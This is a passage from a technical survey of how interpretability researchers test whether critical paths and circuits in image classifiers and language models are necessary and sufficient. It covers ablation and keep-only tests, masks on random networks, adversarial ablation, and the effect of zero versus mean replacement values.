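| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 20.9 | 100 | 0 | 9.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9 | 100 | 0.1 | 97.9 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 23.0 | 100 | 2.1 | 99.96 |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1 | 99.3 | 12.5 | 73.2 |

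On the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, zeroing 82 per cent of each layer changed only one prediction in a thousand, with no gates to amplify what was left. The researchers chose the settings partly by these two tests, but neighbouring settings give similar results. The evidence from the ImageNet network is weaker. Keeping only its path, which takes up two fifths of each layer, still changed one prediction in eight, and widening the path to 66 per cent of each layer left the rate at 13.2 per cent. The rate fell to 0.2 per cent at the widest setting, where the path contained 98.8 per cent of the network.

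The removal rates are also higher than indiscriminate damage would produce. Suppose that ablation destroyed all information about the image, so that the new prediction had nothing to do with the old one. If the ten classes are equally common and the damaged network outputs class c with probability q_c, the two predictions agree with probability

Σ (1/10) · q_c = 1/10,

whatever the values of q_c. About 90 per cent of predictions would change. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, 100 per cent did. Removing a path therefore did more than blind the network: it pushed the network away from its original answer in particular. This is what one would expect if the path holds the evidence for that class and the remaining units hold evidence for the others. The same comparison is of no use on the full ImageNet task, where indiscriminate damage would also bring accuracy close to zero.

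Xie and colleagues divided each path into fifths by relevance and removed one fifth at a time. In three of the networks, removing the top fifth alone changed nearly every prediction. In SADL-2, it changed only 9.13 per cent, and removing each of the other fifths changed 7.65, 3.29, 2.39 and 0.58 per cent. These rates add up to about 23 per cent, so at least about 77 per cent of the images kept their class whichever fifth was removed, although removing the whole path changed the class of every image.

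Xie and colleagues infer that all the neurons on SADL-2's paths are important. The figures suggest something closer to the opposite, that for most images no single fifth of the path is necessary, because the other four fifths can compensate for its loss. The path as a whole passes the removal test, but that is little evidence about any particular unit on it. In SADL-1, removing the top fifth of the path changed 99.1 per cent of predictions, while removing the entire path changed 95.8 per cent. Some images therefore regained their original class when more of the path was removed, so a removal score does not measure how much of the decision has been taken away.

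### Paths for whole classes and tasks

Passing both tests is more impressive when one mask has to work for hundreds of images, because the mask can't be tailored to each of them. Paths do seem to be related to classes. In the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, the paths of two images from the same class shared 67 per cent of their combined units on average, while the paths of images from different classes shared 32 per cent. When Xie and colleagues merged the paths of similar images and applied one mask to all of them, the results held up well. For SADL-2, the merged paths took up only 5.4 per cent of each layer. Removing them changed 98.2 per cent of predictions, and removing everything else changed 1.6 per cent.

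A class path can pass the keep-only test, though, if the damaged network simply answers "cat" to every picture. Xie and colleagues measured each merged path on the images of its own group, so their figures can't rule this out. It is a serious possibility because, when they used a single group per class and shrank SADL-2's paths from 13.9 to 4.1 per cent of each layer, the share of predictions that changed in the keep-only test stayed at 2.4 per cent. If the kept units were still responding to the picture, removing 70 per cent of them should have changed the prediction for at least a few borderline images.

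Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a measure that rules out the cheap pass. They studied a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and asked how well it could tell one kind from all the others. Their score is balanced accuracy:

½ · (share of the class's photographs accepted + share of other photographs rejected).

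A network that always answers "ski resort" accepts every ski resort but rejects nothing, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

Bau and colleagues experimented on the 512 units of the last convolutional layer. For each class, they zeroed one unit at a time and ranked the units by how much this lowered accuracy for that class on the training photographs. They then ran both tests on validation photographs not used for the ranking. The four top units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

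| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against the rest (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| top 4 removed | 64.0 | – |
| top 20 removed | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| only the top 20 kept | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units lowered balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

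This is probably the clearest case in the literature on image classifiers of paths passing both tests. The ranking favoured the removal test but not the keep-only test, which the paths also passed. Removing the 20 units barely affected the other classes, so the network does not need them for recognising images in general. In paths that run through many layers, damage to earlier layers can give the kept units a new role. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by changing nothing before the last convolutional layer, so the 20 kept units had exactly the same activations as in the intact network.

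The clean design supports a narrower conclusion. The 20 units are sufficient only with the twelve convolutional layers beneath them intact, so they are at most the last part of a path. They are also sufficient only for telling ski resorts from everything else. With only these units left in the layer, the network classified 2.1 per cent of all photographs correctly. The units can fairly be said to carry the decision "ski resort" if that decision is a yes-or-no question, but the intact network chooses among 365 answers, and the evidence for the other 364 is mostly in the units that the experimenters removed. The class-specific VGG-16 paths in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* have the same limitation. That paper describes them as much smaller networks that work on their own, but each only for its own class.

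Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found the same selectivity for individual weights across all layers. Their method learns an on/off mask that keeps as few weights as possible while preserving performance on a task. For each class of CIFAR-10, they trained a mask on images of the other nine classes. They prevented the mask from cutting off the missing class in the output layer, so any loss had to come from the layers that detect features. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 per cent in the deeper ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights used only for airplanes, the small network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

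The result supports the idea that a network has parts devoted to single classes, but the mask's training may exaggerate the effect. On images without airplanes, the answer "airplane" is always wrong. Training can therefore reward discarding weights that raise the airplane score, as well as weights that the other nine classes don't use.

The same paper has a cleaner case, which should show that a set of weights does a particular job if any ablation result can. The researchers trained networks to add two pairs of two-digit numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. They then learned a mask that selected the weights for each sum, and tested the network with only those weights and with only the remaining ones. With only the weights for the first sum, an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, got the first sum right 100 per cent of the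 time and the second 1 per cent of the time, which is the rate for guessing. With only the remaining weights, it got the first sum right 2 per cent of the time and the second 100 per cent. The results were reversed for the second sum's mask.

Even here the conclusion depends on what else the experimenters removed. Each pair of numbers has its own inputs and outputs, so removing the weights for the first sum also disconnects its numbers from the network. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the removal in the hidden layers only. When they left the input and output layers intact, the networks got both sums right about 90 per cent of the time, including the sum whose hidden weights were gone. When they restricted those two layers to the weights that a mask for the full task had kept, accuracy on that sum fell to 16 per cent in the LSTM and 7 per cent in a plain feedforward network. Csordás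 and colleagues suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks, each able to do the addition fairly well. The hidden part of the path thus looks largely dispensable in the network as trained, which is the one the claim is about, although it looks necessary in the trimmed network.

### Removing the path and removing other connections

Another way to support a path is to show that the network still works when parts outside it are damaged. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) link the filters of a convolutional network to concepts that people can name, such as "vertical stroke" or "digit 7". They say that a pathway connects two filters in neighbouring layers if the network's attention to a concept at one filter rises and falls with its attention to a concept at the next. They tested the pathways by setting the weights of their connections to zero, and compared this with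 removing other connections and with removing the connections with the smallest weights.

A network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd started at 99.6 per cent accuracy. Removing a few conceptual pathways did little harm, which Mu and colleagues attribute to backups that convey similar information. As the share of removed connections approached 30 per cent, accuracy dropped sharply to about 50 per cent, the level of chance. By contrast, removing nearly 95 per cent of the non-conceptual connections left accuracy at around 60 per cent.

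The pathways do well on the removal test but less well on the keep-only test. A network with its conceptual pathways and a twentieth of its other connections answered a yes-or-no question with accuracy only ten percentage points above chance. The pathways are therefore closer to an incomplete route than to the only route.

Mu and colleagues' second network classifies ten kinds of animal as carnivores or herbivores, and starts at 83.9 per cent accuracy. The non-conceptual and smallest-weight removals lowered accuracy to about 60 per cent, and removing conceptual pathways lowered it to 40. The two groups split the images 6 to 4, so a network that always gives the more common answer scores 60 per cent, and one that always gives the less common answer scores 40. Both results are therefore what one would see if the damaged network gave the same answer for every image. Mu and colleagues infer from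 the worse-than-guessing score of 40 per cent that the removal disrupted essential semantic structures, but the difference between the two results need not have anything to do with semantics.

### Circuits in language models

Gao and colleagues claim most explicitly to have shown both properties. Each of their tasks offers a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. At the keep-only test's target loss of 0.15, a circuit gives the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent (e^−0.15), compared with 50 per cent for guessing (a loss of 0.69). In their models, whose weights are mostly zero, the circuits that meet this target are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability.

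For the removal test, they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. They report the outcome as a curve and call the effect crippling, with slightly more damage from removing larger circuits. The circuits could have failed this test, because the mask search rewarded only low loss and small size. Removing one small circuit would have done little damage to a model with many redundant routes. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, mostly replicates the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits but questions whether the circuits are faithful.

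*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports tests of 75 circuits extracted from ordinary language models for one task. Kept alone, all but two circuits retained at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy. The two exceptions, both in the smallest model, retained 73 and 76 per cent. With the circuit removed, the model got no answers right in 69 cases and at most 1 out of 225 in the other six. Every circuit also did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of connections. These results would be hard to explain if the circuits had nothing to do with the task.

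Passing both tests is informative because many plausible sets of components fail at least one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports graphs of components that did very well on the removal test. Removing a tenth of a traced graph changed the prediction almost as often as removing all of it. In the keep-only test, however, the graphs preserved the prediction between 0 and 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model and on how much of the graph remained. The circuits in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) also fail the keep-only test by themselves, but they nearly pass it when a small share of outside features is restored, starting with the most active. With 3 per cent restored, the circuit recovered about half of the original output, and with 4 per cent it recovered 98 per cent. Control circuits recovered less than a quarter at the same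 point.

Failing the keep-only test is not conclusive either, because a path whose core carries the decision can still fail if the path is too small or too large. *Through the Looking Glass* found that keeping more of a graph sometimes preserved the prediction less often, and argues that a set that really produced the prediction could not do worse when enlarged. This is too strict, since the added components may support a different answer. *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds this in image classifiers, where very small class circuits leave out units needed to identify the class, medium-sized ones are the most accurate, and large ones do worse because they include features that compete with the class.

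### Evidence beyond the two tests

The case for critical paths is strongest when an ablation result predicts something about an intact network. In one example, Bau and colleagues altered more than 1,000 photographs very slightly so that the scene classifier mislabelled them. The units that changed most between the original and altered photographs were those that earlier removals had identified as most important for the two classes involved. When a ski resort was mislabelled as a bedroom, for instance, the detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees became weaker, while detectors of beds and sofas became stronger. The experiment did not replace any unit's value, so the objection that ablation creates an artificial network does not apply.

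Gao and colleagues also worked out how a circuit computes its answer. In one task, the model must decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. According to their analysis, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If so, the average should fall in a very long list, and the model should close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment also misled it in the way the analysis predicted.

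Ordinary models of similar ability also make the mistake on long lists. This makes it weaker evidence for this circuit in particular, since models of this size may fail on long lists for several reasons. The evidence is stronger because the error followed the activation of the one channel that they say holds the average. Still, the prediction came from understanding the circuit's steps, and a list of units that pass both tests would not have been enough to make it.

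Csordás and colleagues tested the assumption behind keep-only results more directly. Earlier work had shown that a well-chosen mask can make a network with random weights perform a task, so a mask can create an ability as well as reveal one. To check whether this had happened in their own experiments, they masked only the early or only the late layers and left the other half intact. If the masked half had begun to compute something new, the intact half should not have been able to use its output. In almost every network they tried, including the small CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy fell only slightly.

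The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, which, unlike a smaller network on the same task, lost much more performance when the researchers masked its early layers. Csordás and colleagues speculate that the large network combines several alternative pathways, and that masking only its early layers cuts some of them in half. The remaining halves could then introduce errors into the answer.

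## The view that a prediction can survive on a path the network never used

A search over masks finds a critical path by looking for a subnetwork that gives the recorded class. Its objective does not depend on how the intact network arrived at that class, so the search may return a subnetwork that gets there by other means, if one exists. That subnetwork will pass the keep-only test, because the test runs the subnetwork and not the original network. Luck could not explain why a randomly chosen tenth of a network would pick the right class out of 1,000 on picture after picture, but critical paths are not chosen at random, so the search itself could explain their success.

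### A silent unit that gives the right answer

Two units are enough to produce the error. Let

p = 4, q = ReLU(3 − p), A = p + q and B = 2.5,

where A and B are the scores of two classes. The following runs use zero as the replacement value.

| Run | p | q | Score A | Score B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact network | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| only q kept | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| q removed | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | A |

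In the intact network, q computes ReLU(−1) = 0, so all of A's score comes from p. Setting p to zero raises the input of q to 3, which gives A a score of 3. The path {q} therefore passes the keep-only test, although q contributed nothing to the original prediction. A graded score would not reveal this problem either. The gap between A and B is 1.5 in the intact network, 0.5 with only q kept and −2.5 with both units ablated, so q gets a faithfulness score of 3/4.

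The removal test catches the error. Removing q replaces a zero with a zero, so the network still predicts A. Under zero ablation, removing any path made up entirely of silent units reproduces the intact network exactly, so such a path can never pass the test. A path that mixes silent and active units may still pass, because removing the active units may change the prediction even if the silent units contributed most to it in the keep-only run.

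### Pruning that selects silent units

Khakzar and colleagues looked for this error in VGG-16, starting with a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. Ordinary greedy pruning scores units by the size of activation times gradient, then repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring unit until the path is small enough. It deletes silent units first because they score zero. The deliberately bad version instead deletes the unit with the smallest nonzero score at each step. Silent units therefore stay while the active units that feed them are removed, and some of the silent units switch on.

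Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and examined the paths that contained 10 per cent of the units. About 69 per cent of the units on these paths had been silent in the intact network. They say that such a path produces the same response as the full network, but their figures measure what the paths contain, not how often the paths preserved the predicted class. The result shows that the pruning objective does not rule out paths made up mostly of silent units. It is not an estimate of what goes wrong in practice, since nobody would use this algorithm to explain a prediction.

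In the same experiment, about 8 per cent of the units on Distillation Guided Routing's paths had also been silent. This smaller number is more worrying because the method has no rule that protects silent units. Every gate started at 1, as in the original method. When the gates started at random values, the paths drifted much further from the active units, probably because random gates alter the network before the search begins. They average one half, so a signal that passes through 13 gated layers shrinks to roughly 1/8,000 of its strength, ignoring the constants that each layer adds. Those constants then largely determine which units are on, so the search starts from an activation pattern that depends little on the picture.

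With paths of 20 per cent and 1 per cent of the units, every search method again selected some originally silent units. In the paths found with gates that start at 1, however, about 92 per cent of the units had been active. Because these paths overlap with contribution-based paths, Khakzar and colleagues conclude that they still roughly contain the critical units, which would explain why Wang, Su and colleagues found them meaningful.

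They disqualify silent units because, in a ReLU network, a positive activation marks a feature that is present in the picture and a zero marks one that is absent. They also prove that a silent unit has a Shapley value of zero. The Shapley value is the average effect of adding a unit to every possible set of other units in its layer, and adding a unit whose activation is zero has no effect. The proof takes the layer's activations as given and treats zero as the value that means "missing". Someone who thinks an absent feature can be evidence, as the lack of stripes helps to tell a horse from a zebra, need not accept that silent units are irrelevant. But this objection doesn't justify treating q as relevant in the example above, because the keep-only run relied on q being active.

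Khakzar and colleagues also generated images to see what the paths respond to. For a picture of figs, they restricted the network to 2 per cent of its units and adjusted an image to maximise the network's response. Paths chosen by contribution scores reproduced the figs without the rest of the picture, while paths chosen by pruning produced what looked like noise, except when the method was Distillation Guided Routing with gates starting at 1. For a picture of a bird, they visualised the top unit of each path in the last convolutional layer. This unit responded to the bird's eye in the contribution-based paths and to feathers in the path from routing gates starting at 1. The top units from the other search methods had no visible connection with the bird. Results from individual pictures illustrate the claim but are only a weak test of it.

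Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting units by their contribution in the intact network, which excludes silent units as long as the cut-off is above zero. This corrects the selection but makes the keep-only test no more reliable, because ablating the other units can still change what the selected units compute. When they use a path to explain a prediction, they avoid this problem by holding every off-path unit at the value it had on the original picture. The prediction is then preserved by construction, so the frozen network can't test the path. It is useful because it is linear in a small region around the picture, so its gradient gives a stable map of the pixels the path responds to.

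Khakzar and colleagues regard the quality of these maps as confirmation that the paths are critical. In one benchmark, they deleted the least important pixels first and measured how much the output changed, where a smaller change means a better map. On ImageNet, the summary score was 0.010 for maps based on unit contributions and 0.041 for maps that applied the same scoring method directly to pixels. This is good evidence for scoring units instead of pixels, but not for contribution paths over searched paths, because they considered it senseless to draw maps from searched paths and included none.

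### Masks on networks with random weights

Setting some of an untrained network's weights to zero, known as masking, can raise its accuracy well above chance. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues started with untrained networks, which are right about 10 per cent of the time on the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They set some of the random weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. Their best simple rule used information from training, because it kept the weights that would have ended up large, with the same sign, if the network had been trained. The masked networks reached 80 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 24 per cent on CIFAR-10. Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised these figures to 86 and 41 per cent.

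Zhou and colleagues then learned the masks by gradient descent, with the weights still frozen at their random values.

| Treatment | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| learned mask, random weights | 95.3 | 65.4 |
| learned mask, constant weights with random signs, rescaled | 98.0 | 76.5 |
| ordinary training of the weights | 97.7 | 78.3 |

The rescaling multiplies the kept weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. Each CIFAR-10 figure is the best result for that treatment across three small convolutional networks.

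In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended the result to ImageNet. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring 30 per cent of weights in each layer, and trained only the scores. In a Wide ResNet-50 whose weights were constants with random signs, the resulting subnetwork classified 73.3 per cent of photographs correctly. A trained ResNet-34 of about the same size as the subnetwork reached the same accuracy, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1 per cent.

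Their explanation is a counting argument. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork happens to have weights close to those of a good network, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them is good is then about

(1 − q)^S.

This goes to zero as the network gets wider, however small q is, because S grows so fast. The CIFAR-10 experiments fit the argument. The masks worked best when they kept 30 to 70 per cent of the weights, the range with the most possible subnetworks, and worst near 0 and 100 per cent.

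Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) later found the same in language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, they masked a random transformer on two translation tasks. With a pretrained embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, the masked networks achieved 98 and 92 per cent of the translation scores of trained ones. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) summarises these experiments and the theory that followed as showing that masking a random network can be as effective as training its weights.

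How far this applies to critical paths depends on how many masks the search can choose from and how many pictures one mask has to work for. VGG-16 has about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ channel masks, or 10¹²⁰⁰. Suppose that each gives the recorded ImageNet class by chance one time in 1,000. About 10¹¹⁹⁷ masks would then pass the keep-only test for a single picture. For N pictures, the number is 10 to the power 1200 − 3N, which falls to one when N reaches 400. This is only a rough guide, because real masks are not independent guesses. It suggests that a search could easily find a mask that passes by chance for one picture, but not one that does so for thousands. There are far more masks over individual weights, since the Wide ResNet-50 has 69 million weights.

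The masked random networks would not pass a keep-only test in the strict sense, because the intact random network only guesses, while researchers trained the masks to give the true labels. But a trained network's predictions mostly agree with the true labels, so a mask that built a new classifier from parts the network never used would match the intact network on most pictures and pass. Csordás and colleagues checked for this with half-masked networks, in which new computations in one half should have confused the other.

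### Circuits that behave unlike the model

The same danger applies to the weight-sparse language models of Gao and colleagues, who reported that their circuits are necessary and sufficient. In the February 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained similar two-layer models on simple stories and extracted circuits with nearly the same search, using zero as the replacement value. The circuits were small and looked interpretable, but comparing them with the intact models gave four reasons to doubt that they describe what those models do.

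In the first task, the model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Around 10 units are enough for a low loss. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense: "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that gave these answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

The nonsense circuit is three times as large as the real one, which Drori calls somewhat reassuring. The model already distinguishes male from female names to predict pronouns, so the search only had to create a connection from the name's gender to an arbitrary word. But if the search can create a connection that the model does not use, a low loss on the real task does not show that the model's own computation connects gender to pronoun. The smaller the real circuit is relative to the nonsense one, the harder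 it is to dismiss as an artifact of the search.

A second discrepancy appeared in a circuit for the real pronoun task. In the intact model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name and retrieves information from it. The circuit contained none of the units that determine where this head attends, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the words. It still retrieved the right information because the circuit had kept only units that respond strongly to names and barely to other words. The circuit gives the right pronoun, but anyone who read it as an account of the model would conclude that the model can choose the pronoun without locating the name.

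Some units also changed their function. One unit activated positively on male names in the intact model but negatively on female names in the circuit. In the circuit, another unit detected questions and adjusted the score of the question mark accordingly. It can't have done this in the intact model, where its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. A search for silent units could miss such cases, because a unit can be active in both runs but function differently in each.

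The fourth finding concerns prompts outside the set used for the search. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Every prompt in the search contained one male and one female name, so two rules give the right answer:

- use the pronoun that matches the first name;
- use the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender, and the second rule is then always wrong. Drori's intact model was right 89 per cent of the time on mixed prompts and 81 per cent on same-gender prompts, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule.

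Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule. Others did much better. All 77 had done well on the prompts used for the search, so a keep-only test on those prompts could not have distinguished between them.

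The model may still contain something like the second rule. A model that used only the first name should do equally well on both kinds of prompt, but this one did somewhat worse when the genders matched. A small influence from the second name would explain the difference, although other explanations are possible. Some of the bad circuits may therefore be real but minor routes that the search returned instead of the main one. Drori adds that all 100 runs used the same settings, chosen in a single earlier sweep, so they may not be fully independent.

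Drori attributes these results to the pruning algorithm and says they have little bearing on whether training models with sparse weights is worthwhile. All four results involve circuits that a search had selected for low loss in keep-only runs, so they also don't show that ablation is unreliable in general. Drori expects circuits selected by attribution scores to be more faithful because this selection optimises the loss less directly, but did not test this.

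Drori tried to check the circuits by removal, but the results were inconclusive. Drori ablated the units of the intact model one at a time and counted how many of the 20 whose removal did the most damage were in the circuit. All the circuits examined did badly on this test, but many of the missing units were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that these units only keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant would, and is not convinced that a faithful circuit has to include them.

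### Ablating only part of the rest

A comment under Drori's post proposes a different explanation and a stricter test. In a large network, a search can choose a set of units to ablate that matter individually but whose effects cancel when they all go together. Suppose that the gap between the scores of classes A and B is

h + u − v − 1, with h = 2, u = 5 and v = 5.

The intact network has a gap of 1, so it predicts A. Keeping only h also gives a gap of 1, and removing h gives −1, so {h} passes both tests. But ablating u alone gives −4, and the network switches to B. Whether u and v belong to the path is debatable, since their contributions cancel. Still, an account that mentions only h leaves out that the prediction depends on this cancellation.

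The stricter test requires the prediction to survive when the experimenter ablates any part of what lies outside the path, including ablations that only turn a component down. Let g be a component's importance, which is 1 if it must stay and 0 if it is dispensable. The component's activity is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r between 0 and 1.

If g is 1, m is always 1, but if g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1. Setting every r to 0 gives the ordinary keep-only test, and setting every r to 1 gives the intact network. The stricter test covers everything in between. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) draws the values of r at random. Its components are pieces of the weight matrices rather than neurons or channels.

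In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added an adversary, an optimiser that picks the values of r that do the most damage. They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 working components. On the prompt "The princess lost", the intact model gives the next word "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the components behind this prediction twice, once with the ordinary keep-only objective and once with an objective that included random and adversarial ablations.

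| Components kept | Probability of "her", keep-only run | Rest ablated at random | Rest ablated by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, from the ordinary search | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, from the stricter search | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components do very well in the keep-only run and even better under random partial ablation, but fail completely against the adversary. Random ablation was too lenient as a search objective as well. A search that used it without the adversary returned 14 components, and these also fell below 0.0005. The 150 components did far better, though Bushnaq and colleagues say even this set does not capture all the relevant computation.

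Circuits from the ordinary search often do better than the model itself, which they also take as a sign of unfaithfulness. The table only weakly supports this, since the 150 components exceed the model's 0.586 by even more than those circuits do. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's own probability.

In a second example, the stricter test gives a similar result to removal from the intact model. The prompt opens an angle bracket before the letters u and v, and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues extracted 158 components for this prediction. When they removed those belonging to the output of the first of the model's middle attention layers from the intact model, at the position of the letter v, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same components from the extracted set, the probability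 stayed at about 1 in a keep-only run but fell to 0.021 under adversarial ablation. The ordinary keep-only run therefore did not reveal that the set had lost components the intact model depends on.

The network did use the six components that the keep-only search found for "her", but it used much else as well. The six correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main routes in the larger set. One route carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other recognises the verb and raises the score of pronouns that could follow it. Removing a single one of the six from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his". The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". According to Bushnaq and colleagues, they lack the machinery that suppresses competing predictions.

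In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that their results cast some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. The doubt is reasonable, because most searches select paths solely by their keep-only result. But the evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one small model, which is too little to show how many published paths would fail.

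An unrestricted adversary would also reject paths that most people would accept. Suppose that 1,000 idle components each shift the gap between two answers by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that ablates only the downward half moves the gap by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that must use the same mask for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't exploit the noise on one input. That restriction doesn't help when a path is fitted to a single prompt, and some of the fall from 0.895 may come from such noise. A set can withstand much of the attack, as the 150 components did, although the search had selected them for doing so.

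Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much resistance to ablation a faithful account needs. Their decomposition diverges only moderately from the original model after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, but breaks down after 160. They suggest that a faithful account should withstand the ablations someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model, on the inputs that matter for that purpose.

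## Zero, mean and other replacement values

Every ablation replaces a unit's activation with some number. Wang, Su and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Bau and colleagues all used zero when they tested image classifiers, while Gao and colleagues used averages in their language models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that this choice partly determines what the test measures. They conclude that nobody can say which circuit is best for a set of inputs without specifying the ablation method. If they are right, "necessary" and "sufficient" are incomplete descriptions unless the experimenter also states the replacement value and any data it came from.

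### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier works on language models and found that no two were the same. They then took the best-studied circuit, the one in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, and repeated its keep-only test with different settings. The score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that survives:

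score = 100 · (gap between the two names with only the circuit kept) / (gap in the intact model).

The original test used averages over prompts that name three different people, so that no name repeats and no answer is correct. It gave a score of 87 per cent. All the following variations use the same circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| ablate connections instead of whole components | much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own word positions |
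| use the activation from one other prompt instead of an average | lower |
| ignore word positions when deciding what to keep | lower |
| average over more reference prompts | higher with each increase |
| average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the average gaps | much higher |

Some of this sensitivity comes from how the scores are averaged. Suppose the intact model has gaps of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 100 per cent, while averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5. When the intact model barely prefers either name, the denominator is near zero, which probably explains why a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Even without these outliers, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model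 on average but not on many individual prompts.

Sampling error in the replacement values may explain both the second and fourth rows of the table. If a unit's activation varies across the reference prompts with standard deviation σ, an average over n prompts differs from the true mean by about σ/√n. That is 0.38σ for seven prompts, roughly the number per sentence template in the original test, and 0.1σ for 100. Copying the activation from one other prompt is the case n = 1, with an error of about σ. Larger reference sets would then raise the score because they add less noise to the model. Miller and colleagues found a clear difference between averaging and copying when they ablated whole components, but the difference was not statistically significant when they ablated connections.

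Noise cannot explain the result for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays in the language model Pythia-2.8B. When the whole model was ablated with averages, it named the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance level. When activations were instead copied from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy fell to zero. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the copied activations supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The circuit on its own also scored zero with copied activations, but did far better with averages. Its discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the zero doesn't refute them, but a reader who saw only that score would think the circuit worthless.

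A tiny transformer shows how the replacement value can determine whether a connection belongs to a circuit. Its weights were compiled from a short program rather than trained, so there is no doubt about what it computes. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each letter. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. Copying its activation from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every string, so a test that copies activations excludes it. An earlier benchmark scored searches that copied activations against the circuit defined by zeroing, and all three search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored the searches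 against the circuit that copying requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

This supports their position better than the variation in scores does. An experimenter can fix noisy averages with more data and choose a sensible formula for percentages, but can't determine from any amount of data whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

### What zero and the mean delete

Write h for a unit's activation on the input being tested and h̄ for its average over a reference set. The activation has two parts:

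h = h̄ + (h − h̄).

A unit's activation h is the sum of its average level, h̄, and its response to the particular input, h − h̄. If the unit adds w·h to a class score, zero ablation removes both w·h̄ and w·(h − h̄), while mean ablation removes only w·(h − h̄).

Take a unit with h = 11 on the current image and an average of 10, and two classes with the scores

A = h − 9 and B = 0.5.

The intact network gives A a score of 2 and predicts A. Setting the unit to zero lowers A's score to −9 and changes the prediction to B. Setting it to its mean lowers A's score only to 1, and the prediction stays the same. The path {h} therefore passes the removal test under zero ablation but fails it under mean ablation.

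Both results are correct, but they concern different claims. The network needs the unit because it supplies about 10 on every image, and the constant −9 depends on that. But the network would also have predicted A on an average image, so this image's extra 1 did not change the prediction. A critical path is supposed to explain the decision on one input, so the mean is the better choice for this unit. The result for zero would matter to someone who wanted to delete the unit to save memory.

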